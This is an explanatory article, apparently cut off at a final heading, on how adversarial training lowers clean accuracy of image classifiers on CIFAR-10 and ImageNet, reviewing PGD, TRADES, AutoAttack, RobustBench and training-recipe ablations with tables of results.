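# How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2017 to 2026

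## What the clean-accuracy drop is and how it is measured

Adversarial training makes an image classifier more resistant to small changes designed to cause errors. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each image in whatever direction most raises the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and the classifier then learns from the altered image with its correct label. Classifiers trained this way resist such changes far better than normally trained ones do, but they usually misclassify more unaltered images. The clean-accuracy drop is the percentage of unaltered test images that a normally trained classifier gets right minus the percentage that the adversarially trained one gets right.

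Most measurements use one of two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and 10,000 of them form the test set. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and roughly 100 times as many pixels per image (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). Most papers test on its 50,000 validation images. Many more groups have the resources to experiment on CIFAR-10, so there is more evidence for it.

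### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is a misclassified image that is very close to a correctly classified one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an image x of class c as any image z within distance ε of x that has all pixel values between 0 and 1 and that the classifier assigns to a class other than c. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured.

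Under the ℓ∞ measure, ε caps the change to any single value. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means the attacker can change each red, green and blue value of each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. The ℓ2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly changes each by only 2.3 steps, although the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The accuracy drop under one budget is therefore a poor guide to the drop under the other.

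### The training objective and one step of PGD

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

> min over θ of E( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here E is the average over the data and S is the set of all changes δ within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training against it. Because S includes δ = 0, the inner maximum is never lower than the loss on the unaltered image. The objective is therefore an upper bound on the clean loss, and minimising it is a different task from minimising the clean loss. The network has to correctly classify every image in a box around each training image. Mądry and colleagues found that this takes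 much more capacity than classifying unaltered images alone. When trained this way, some of their small networks gave the same answer for every input, although the same networks learned well from unaltered images.

Exact solutions to the inner problem are out of reach for deep networks, so training relies on an approximation, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update is:

> xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

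Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on CIFAR-10, with a step size α of 2 and a budget of 8, both in brightness steps. If a colour value is 100 in the original image, this budget lets it range from 92 to 108. PGD starts it at a random point in that range, say 105. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss on the current image, ∇ₓL, whose sign for each colour value shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. PGD ignores the gradient's size and uses only its sign. If the sign is positive, PGD raises the value by 2, to 107, and it moves every other value in the image up or down by 2 in the same way. Another upward step would take the value to 109, so the projection Π would return it to 108, the nearest permitted value. Brightness limits also apply, so a value that began at 3 can only range from 0 to 11.

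After the seventh step, the optimiser updates the network's weights on the resulting image, as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update reduces the adversarial loss under certain smoothness conditions. Real networks violate those conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss fall steadily. A single large step takes less computation, because each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. But at this perturbation budget, their networks trained with single steps overfitted to one-step perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

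### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is generally intractable. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may find a perturbation that the first one missed. A badly tuned attack therefore makes the defence look more robust than it is, and PGD with a fixed step size is easy to tune badly.

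Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune the attacks themselves. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a loss made from ratios of differences between class scores, which still works when large scores make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded 10 points. Its result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%,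 AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy side by side. It accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, classify deterministically, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often obstruct gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness. Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained weights. The rules don't require adversarial training, and some entries use other approaches, such as pruned networks or mixtures of several classifiers.

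### The drop and its baselines

As a formula:

> drop = clean accuracy of the undefended baseline − clean accuracy of the adversarially trained model

Drops are in percentage points, and a positive drop is a loss of clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compiles such drops for 186 RobustBench models, subtracts in the opposite order, so its losses are negative.

The measured drop then depends on the baseline. The fairest comparison is with the same network, trained normally in the same study. Mądry and colleagues reported 95.2% for their wide network after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a drop of 7.9 points. If a study gives no such figure, the baseline can be the accuracy reported elsewhere for the same architecture or, failing that, for a related one. Bunzel, for example, uses a WRN-40-8 (a wide residual network with 40 layers and width factor 8) as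 a stand-in for the much larger WRN-70-16. A leaderboard may provide a single reference model for all its entries, as RobustBench does for CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 that has 94.78% clean accuracy. Another option is the best classifier available at the time, whatever its architecture.

How much the choice matters is plain from a single case, a WRN-28-10 of 2023 with 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy at 8/255:

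| Baseline | Baseline clean accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model of RobustBench, WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 2.3 |
| WRN-28-10 as measured by Recht and colleagues | 95.9% | 3.5 |
| WRN-28-10 in the compilation by Bunzel | 96.0% | 3.6 |
| Best classifier up to 2023, according to Bunzel | 99.50% | 7.1 |

The drop triples from top to bottom, although the model is the same throughout. Even the three baselines with the same architecture differ by more than a percentage point, presumably because different people trained them with different recipes.

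The drop can also be negative. Croce and colleagues point to a model with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 whose clean accuracy is 95.74%, almost one percentage point above the reference, but this model is a WRN-70-16, a far bigger network than the reference. At the ℓ∞ budget, two entries reach 95.19% and 95.23%. Both combine an adversarially trained WRN-70-16 with a ResNet-152, so they don't show how much clean accuracy a single network loses through adversarial training.

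### Points and error rates

When the baseline makes few errors, a small drop in points can be a large relative increase in errors. The RobustBench reference model, used here as the baseline, misclassifies 522 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A model with 93.68% clean accuracy is 1.10 points lower and misclassifies 632, about 21% more. A model with 87.14% is 7.64 points lower and misclassifies 1,286, about 2.5 times as many as the baseline.

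The *RobustBench* software documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues lists a normally trained ImageNet ResNet-50 at 76.52% clean accuracy and an adversarially trained one at 64.02%, with a robust accuracy of 34.96% at 4/255. The drop of 12.5 points is much larger than the 7.64 on CIFAR-10, but the error rate rises by a smaller factor, about 1.5, from 23.48% to 35.98%. The drop in points gives the number of extra errors per hundred images, while the ratio may matter more to someone used to the failure rate of a system already in use. Readers can calculate either measure from the other if the baseline accuracy is also reported.

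### Which differences are noise

A test accuracy is an estimate from a finite sample of images. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of images, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. With n = 10,000, the margin is ±0.44 points for the RobustBench reference model (p = 0.9478) and ±0.66 points for the 87.14% model. Recht and colleagues computed an exact interval of 95.5% to 96.3% for their WRN-28-10, which is about as wide as the reference model's interval.

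A drop is the difference between two such estimates, so it carries the error of both. If the two models' errors were independent, the 1.10-point drop would have a margin of ±0.65 points, giving a range of about 0.5 to 1.7 points. In practice, both models classify the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. This cancels part of the noise, because only the images that exactly one model gets right affect the drop. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap for 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

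This matters most on ImageNet, where the RobustBench evaluation command uses only 5,000 of the 50,000 images. Croce and colleagues drew this fixed subset at random because running AutoAttack on every image takes too much compute. The margin for the normally trained ResNet-50 grows from ±0.37 points on the full set to ±1.17 on the subset. For a difference between two models on the subset, the margin is about ±1.1 points if their errors overlap as much as the average Mania and colleagues found across 66 models, and ±1.7 if their errors are independent. The overlap may well be smaller between a normally trained and an adversarially trained network. As a rough rule, differences below half a point on CIFAR-10 or one point on the ImageNet subset are too small to interpret.

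These margins do not cover every source of variation. Croce and colleagues found that clean accuracy on the subset changed by up to 0.16 points between software versions, and their documentation lists the normally trained ResNet-50 at 76.52% in one table and 76.72% in another. Retraining a network from a new random start also changes its accuracy. AutoAttack's randomness is negligible, with a standard deviation below 0.02 points across seeds. The measured drop may also depend on which test images are used. When Recht and colleagues collected new CIFAR-10 test images by the original procedure, each point of difference between classifiers on the old set became about 1.7 points on the new one. The experiment did not establish that adversarially trained models follow the same trend, but if they do, the standard test set understates the drop on new images.

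### Why the drop needs the robust accuracy beside it

A small drop in clean accuracy is meaningful only alongside the perturbation budget and robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard entry for *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* has a clean accuracy of 93.79%, a drop of 0.99 points from the reference. The 93.68% model has a slightly larger drop of 1.10 points, but it classifies 7,371 of 10,000 images correctly under AutoAttack, while the Jacobian model classifies only 26 correctly (0.26%). A normally trained network also has almost no robustness, and its drop is zero. Of two models, the one with the smaller drop is better only if it is at least as robust under the same attack.

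There are four kinds of evidence on the size of the drop. Paired comparisons, in which one study trains the same network with and without adversarial training, come closest to isolating its effect, but only for that network and those settings. Experiments that change one part of the training recipe at a time can show which choices recover clean accuracy and how much they reduce robustness. Leaderboards track how well the best published models perform under a common attack, but those models differ in architecture, data and compute as well as training method. Compilations that use outside baselines measure how far robust models fall short of the ordinary classifiers a user could have chosen instead, and adversarial training is only one cause of that gap.

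## Early CIFAR-10 experiments that trained the same network both ways, 2017 to 2019

The earliest CIFAR-10 experiments that trained the same network with and without adversarial training, from 2017 to 2019, found that it lowered clean accuracy by about 7 to 13 points at the usual ℓ∞ budget. These results are dated, because the adversarially trained networks withstood attack on only about half of the test images and later training recipes raised both clean and robust accuracy. The experiments still show what the size of the drop depended on, because between them they varied the network's width, the perturbation budget, the amount of training data and the weight on robustness.

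### A simple and a wide network

Mądry and colleagues used two residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. One was a small standard ResNet, and the other, which later papers list as WRN-34-10, was the same network with layers ten times as wide. They trained each network three ways: on unaltered images, on images from seven-step PGD, and on images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM is a one-step attack that changes every colour value by the maximum allowed, here 8 brightness levels, in the direction that raises the loss. Their hardest test was PGD with 20 steps of 2 levels each.

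With PGD training, the wide network's clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, a drop of 7.9 points. The simple network's fell from 92.7% to 79.4%, a drop of 13.3 points. The extra width added 2.5 points of clean accuracy under normal training and 7.9 points under PGD training. The simple network was also slightly less robust, with a robust accuracy of 43.7% against the wide network's 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues attributed the simple network's worse results to the extra capacity that adversarial training needs. If they are right, part of a small network's drop in clean accuracy comes from its size, and a larger network would avoid that part.

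FGSM training reduced clean accuracy less. It fell by 5.3 points to 87.4% in the simple network and by 4.9 points to 90.3% in the wide one. But both networks had a robust accuracy of 0.0% under PGD. The wide network had overfitted to one-step perturbations and classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, a higher share than for unaltered images.

### Larger perturbation budgets

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the drop in clean accuracy at several perturbation budgets. They used a small ResNet from the code Mądry's group had published, which reached 92.20% accuracy with normal training. They also tried batches in which half the images were unaltered, to check whether the drop came from training only on adversarial images.

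| Budget ε | Clean, all adversarial | Drop | Robust | Clean, half and half | Drop | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 89.64% | 2.56 | 69.92% | 90.13% | 2.07 | 69.10% |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 86.54% | 5.66 | 57.79% | 88.27% | 3.93 | 55.60% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 79.57% | 12.63 | 41.93% | 84.72% | 7.48 | 37.56% |
| ℓ2 20/255 | 91.77% | 0.43 | 84.70% | 92.04% | 0.16 | 83.94% |
| ℓ2 80/255 | 88.38% | 3.82 | 68.69% | 88.95% | 3.25 | 67.29% |
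| ℓ2 320/255 | 75.75% | 16.45 | 39.76% | 81.74% | 10.46 | 34.45% |

Each doubling of the ℓ∞ budget slightly more than doubled the drop in clean accuracy. At the smallest ℓ2 budget, about 0.08, the drop of 0.43 points is too small to distinguish from noise, yet adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 45.60% to 84.70%. The network could therefore gain some robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and the large losses came from training against larger perturbations.

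Mixing unaltered images into the training batches reduced the drop in clean accuracy at every perturbation budget, but it also reduced robust accuracy. At ℓ∞ 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by 5.15 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.37 points. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the two changes were usually roughly proportional. Some of the drop in clean accuracy remained even when half of every batch was unaltered images.

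### Is the drop a small-sample effect?

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes, drawn from CIFAR-10, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They varied the size because data augmentation, the common practice of training on cropped, flipped or otherwise varied copies of each image, helps most when data are scarce. Adversarial training is similar, except that it uses the most confusing variation, so it might also be expected to improve clean accuracy.

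With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST, but the benefit was smaller on the other two datasets. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then reversed. With the full training sets, including CIFAR-10's, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images than the normally trained ones.

Tsipras and colleagues made a stronger theoretical claim, that a drop in clean accuracy can persist even with unlimited data. They proved it for an artificial task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One feature of each input equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. The other d features are each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small, so each one alone predicts the class poorly, but their average can predict it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a standard deviation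 of 0.01 and a mean of 0.03 times the label, which is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by twice its mean, towards the wrong class. The average then points to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is safe, because it is always +1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign. A classifier that uses this feature alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The general theorem covers every possible classifier for the task:

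> if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy is at most δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

The CIFAR-10 curves are consistent with this account but don't establish it, because they stop at the full training set of 50,000 images and more data might close the gap. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed that robust learning can need far more samples than ordinary learning, even in a simple data model. Tsipras and colleagues point out that a classifier in that model can be both robust and accurate once it has enough data. If CIFAR-10 is similar, 50,000 images may be plenty for normal training but far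 too few for adversarial training. The gap would then widen at first and close only with more images than the experiment used.

Some of the gap at 50,000 images may also come from the network's size, since Mądry and colleagues had already found that a small ResNet loses much more clean accuracy than a wide one. The theorem doesn't establish whether real photographs resemble the artificial task, and Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark. They suggest that ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and lose it when adversarial training makes those features unusable.

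### The MIT robustness library

In 2019 Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, from Mądry's group at MIT, released *robustness*, a software library with trained models. Its CIFAR-10 models all use ResNet-50, a deeper standard network. The normally trained model has 95.25% clean accuracy and the one adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 has 87.03%, a drop of 8.22 points. This drop is close to that of the wide network of 2017, but robust accuracy was higher, at 53.29% under 100 steps of PGD.

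The developers reused the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) of normal training for adversarial training, without tuning them. They expected tuning to raise the robust accuracies by a few points but made no prediction about clean accuracy. The 8.22-point loss of clean accuracy was measured with these untuned settings, and better ones might have reduced it.

The library also has models for three ℓ2 budgets:

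| Training budget (ℓ2) | Clean | Drop | Robust at 0.25 | Robust at 0.5 | Robust at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 2.48 | 81.19% | 62.13% | 20.66% |
| 0.5 | 90.83% | 4.42 | 82.31% | 70.11% | 40.22% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 13.63 | 75.53% | 68.61% | 52.61% |

At a test budget of 0.25, the model trained at 0.5 is the most robust, but it leads the model trained at 0.25 by only about one point and has 1.94 points less clean accuracy. The model trained at 1.0 is less accurate than the one trained at 0.5 on unaltered images and at test budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, and is more accurate only at 1.0. The choice of training budget therefore had a large effect on the drop in clean accuracy, and a poor choice could lower clean accuracy without improving robustness.

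### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the compromise an explicit setting. They started from an identity. A classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways: it already misclassifies the unaltered image, or it classifies that image correctly but some permitted change crosses the decision boundary. The share of images in the first group is the natural error, and the share in the second is the boundary error. So:

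> robust error = natural error + boundary error

Neither error is a smooth function of the network's parameters, so gradient methods cannot minimise them directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a differentiable loss and called the resulting method TRADES:

> min over θ of E( L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the image x. L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with its correct label y, and it stands in for the natural error. L(f(x), f(x′)) measures how much the network's prediction changes between the unaltered image and an altered one, x′. The maximum is its value for the alteration that changes the prediction most, and this stands in for the boundary error. The weight 1/λ sets how much this second term counts. Mądry's objective has no such weight and no separate term for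 the unaltered image, because it compares the prediction for the altered image with the correct label.

The second term compares the network's predictions without using the label. If the network classifies a cat as a dog with the same confidence before and after the attack, only the ordinary loss penalises the error. The second term can therefore be computed on unlabelled images, and some later methods used it that way.

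Training alternates between an attack and a weight update, as in Mądry's method. The attack cannot start at the unaltered image, where the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so it starts from a copy with tiny random noise added. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues then took ten PGD steps of size 0.007 within a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255, slightly below the usual budget), with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

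*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the comparison as a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are the same. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat 90% for cat and 10% for dog, and the attack changes this to 60% and 40%. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The total loss is 0.33 if the divergence has a weight of 1, and 1.46 if it has a weight of 6.

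A less confident network might give 60% and 40% both before and after the attack. Its divergence is zero and its ordinary loss is −ln 0.6, so its total loss is 0.51 whatever the weight. The confident network has the lower total loss when the weight is 1, but the less confident one does when the weight is 6. A high weight therefore favours stable predictions even when they fit the unaltered images less well.

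When the weight on robustness is extreme, the network stops distinguishing the classes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line whose class alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows every strip makes no errors without an attack, but every point is close enough to a boundary for the attacker to change its predicted class, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without the attack. As the weight on robustness grows, TRADES moves from the first classifier towards the second.

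### The weight sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten different weights and tested each version with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2.0 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3.0 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
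| 4.0 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The sweep doesn't include a normally trained ResNet-18, so it doesn't show the drop in clean accuracy directly, but any difference in clean accuracy between rows is also a difference in the drop. Clean accuracy differs by 9.59 points between the two ends of the sweep. The network, data and perturbation budget are the same throughout, so a large part of the drop depended on a setting that the trainer chose.

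As the weight increased, each extra point of robust accuracy meant losing much more clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.18. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.39. Researchers usually competed on robust accuracy, so they had reason to accept even that last trade, and the drops in clean accuracy published in this period are probably towards the high end. On MNIST, a similar sweep changed clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, presumably because the task is easier.

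Zhang and colleagues also trained a WRN-34-10, and for this network they reported the clean accuracy of normal training, 95.29%. With a weight of 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy, a drop of 6.65 points, and 49.14% robust accuracy. With a weight of 6, it reached 84.92% clean accuracy, a drop of 10.37 points, and 56.61% robust accuracy. In the identity above, the higher weight raised the natural error from 11.36% to 15.08% and lowered the boundary error from 39.50% to 28.31%.

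TRADES with a weight of 1 had higher clean and robust accuracy than Mądry's published network, which scored 87.30% and 47.04% under the same test. A change of method could evidently recover some clean accuracy without reducing robustness. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the loss function, because small differences in training also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues ran Mądry's method on the same architecture, they got 85.49% clean accuracy, a drop of 9.80 points, compared with the 7.9 points Mądry and colleagues had found.

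### The paired results together

Most robust accuracies from these years are a few points too high, because they come from PGD and AutoAttack did not yet exist. Running PGD for more steps did not reveal the overestimate. For TRADES with a weight of 6, going from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, but RobustBench lists 53.08% under AutoAttack. MadryLab's ResNet-50 went from 53.49% at 20 steps to 53.29% at 100, and to 49.25% under AutoAttack. Some other attacks of the time were much weaker than PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack as Zhang and colleagues ran it, the same TRADES network appeared to have 81.24% robust accuracy.

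In the table, an asterisk marks each PGD figure that AutoAttack later lowered, and the last column gives the lower figure from the ℓ∞ leaderboard. For Mądry's wide network, the leaderboard lists a clean accuracy of 87.14%, compared with 87.3% in the paper. The PGD figures without an AutoAttack counterpart are probably too high as well.

| Study and method | Network | ε | Baseline clean | Robust model's clean | Drop | Robust (PGD) | Robust (AutoAttack) |
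|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD | Simple ResNet | 8/255 | 92.7% | 79.4% | 13.3 | 43.7% | – |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 | 45.8%* | 44.04% |
| Tsipras and colleagues, PGD | Small ResNet | 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 12.63 | 41.93% | – |
| MadryLab, PGD | ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 95.25% | 87.03% | 8.22 | 53.29%* | 49.25% |
| MadryLab, PGD | ResNet-50 | ℓ2 0.5 | 95.25% | 90.83% | 4.42 | 70.11% | – |
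| Zhang and colleagues, Mądry's method | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 95.29% | 85.49% | 9.80 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, weight 1 | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 95.29% | 88.64% | 6.65 | 48.90% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, weight 6 | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 95.29% | 84.92% | 10.37 | 56.43%* | 53.08% |

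## Which changes to the training recipe moved CIFAR-10 clean accuracy

In 2020, a carefully trained wide network reached about 86% clean accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 using only the CIFAR-10 training images. By 2025, the highest figure for a single adversarially trained network was 95.76%. Most of the increase came from millions of generated training images and the long training runs that used them. Many improvements adopted around 2020, including early stopping, raised robust accuracy but left clean accuracy flat or slightly lower.

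The best evidence comes from ablations, which change one part of the recipe at a time. Most lack a normally trained baseline, so they show how much a change affects clean accuracy but not the full drop from normal training. Results below are for ℓ∞ 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

### Early stopping

Adversarially trained networks become less robust if training goes on too long, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked shortly after the first cut, then fell for the rest of the run, even as the network kept improving on attacked versions of its training images. Early stopping keeps the weights from the peak instead of the final ones.

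| Method and budget | Network | Clean at peak robustness | Clean at end | Robust at peak | Robust at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wide ResNet, width factor 10 | 86.1% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wide ResNet, width factor 10 | 84.1% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 49.4% |
| PGD, ℓ2 128/255 | PreActResNet-18 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 68.9% |

Robust accuracy here is accuracy under PGD. For the wide network with PGD training, early stopping raised robust accuracy by 8.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points. The final clean accuracies are averages over the last five epochs. Sampling noise could explain the decrease in clean accuracy in any single row, but clean accuracy fell in all three, so early stopping probably does slightly increase the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

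The peak in robust accuracy is easy to find without looking at the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, stopped training a PreActResNet-18 when its robust accuracy on them was highest, and got 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing the checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) by its robust accuracy on the test set gave 53.3%.

Early stopping also changed the comparison between PGD training and TRADES, the 2019 method with an adjustable weight on robustness. At their peaks, the PGD network was 2.0 points more accurate on clean images than the TRADES network and 1.8 points more robust. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from early stopping in its code, which ended training one epoch after the learning rate fell. The result is less one-sided under AutoAttack. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a WRN-28-10 both ways and kept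 the best checkpoint each time. PGD training gave 87.49% clean accuracy and 50.96% robust accuracy. TRADES with a weight of 6 gave 85.35% and 51.88%, which is 2.14 points lower on clean accuracy and 0.92 points higher on robust accuracy.

### Settings that papers rarely matched

By 2020, researchers were comparing adversarial training methods that used different basic settings. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tabulated the settings of 21 methods for CIFAR-10, which ranged from 30 to 300 epochs and used batch sizes from 32 to 256. According to their table, Mądry's group did not use early stopping in 2017, so the 7.9-point drop in clean accuracy for the group's wide network was probably measured after the network's robustness had peaked.

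Pang and colleagues started from a default recipe, PGD training for 110 epochs with early stopping, and changed one setting at a time. The table lists some of their results for a ResNet-18, in order of clean accuracy.

| Change to the default recipe | Clean | Robust (PGD) | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU activation | 80.42% | 52.21% | – |
| Learning rate raised gradually over 10 epochs | 82.45% | 53.43% | 48.26% |
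| **None** | **82.52%** | **53.58%** | **48.51%** |
| Perturbation budget raised gradually over 10 epochs | 82.64% | 53.65% | 48.44% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 82.73% | 54.22% | 49.20% |
| Softplus activation | 82.80% | 54.30% | – |
| Adam optimiser | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |
| Batch size 512 instead of 128 | 83.40% | 50.69% | – |
| Batch normalisation in eval mode during the attack | 83.48% | 53.64% | 48.75% |
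| Attack stopped early | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |

Several of these changes had no measurable effect on clean accuracy, and only the last one changed it by more than 2.1 points. That gain came with a loss of robustness, as the last row also has one of the lowest AutoAttack figures.

### Changes that mainly affected robustness

Pang and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, affected robustness more than any other setting they examined. Of the 21 methods in their survey, four used a value of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. A slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, which is more than the claimed gain from most new methods. With a smaller value, a WRN-34-10 learned faster but began to lose robustness sooner. A value of 0.0005 gave the best robustness, even when Pang and colleagues lowered the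 learning rate earlier for the smaller values to avoid that loss.

Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target probability from 100% and spreads the remainder over the other classes, which discourages overconfident predictions. Smoothing of 0.2 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.69 points in the ResNet-18 and 0.81 points in a WRN-34-10 (from 52.19% to 53.00%). Clean accuracy rose by 0.21 points in the ResNet-18 and 0.02 points in the WRN-34-10 (from 86.07% to 86.09%), both well within the noise.

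The activation function, which a network applies to the values passing between its layers, mattered mostly when the choice was bad. The default, ReLU, sets negative values to zero, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. Softplus, which rounds off that corner, raised clean accuracy by 0.28 points and PGD accuracy by 0.72. GELU is also smooth but lowered clean accuracy by 2.10 points, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the differences. Pang and colleagues used activation settings recommended for ImageNet, and tuning them for CIFAR-10 might have changed the ranking.

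Another common addition is weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average for testing. Wang and colleagues list 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% AutoAttack accuracy for a PreActResNet-18 with PGD training and weight averaging. The closest result they list without averaging is a ResNet-18 with 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% AutoAttack accuracy. This suggests that averaging adds roughly 3 points of robustness and about half a point of clean accuracy, but the comparison is rough because the networks differ slightly and the training schedules also differ.

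Rice and colleagues tried to prevent the late drop in robustness with stronger data augmentation. They tested cutout, which masks a square patch of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Both reduced the drop, but neither did better than early stopping. At its best checkpoint, a PreActResNet-18 had 53.3% robust accuracy with cutout and 53.7% with mixup, against 53.3% with ordinary training. Only extra images helped substantially. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint to 59.8%. Later recipes also added images, and this was the change that raised clean accuracy as well.

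### Clean accuracy gained from the normalisation mode

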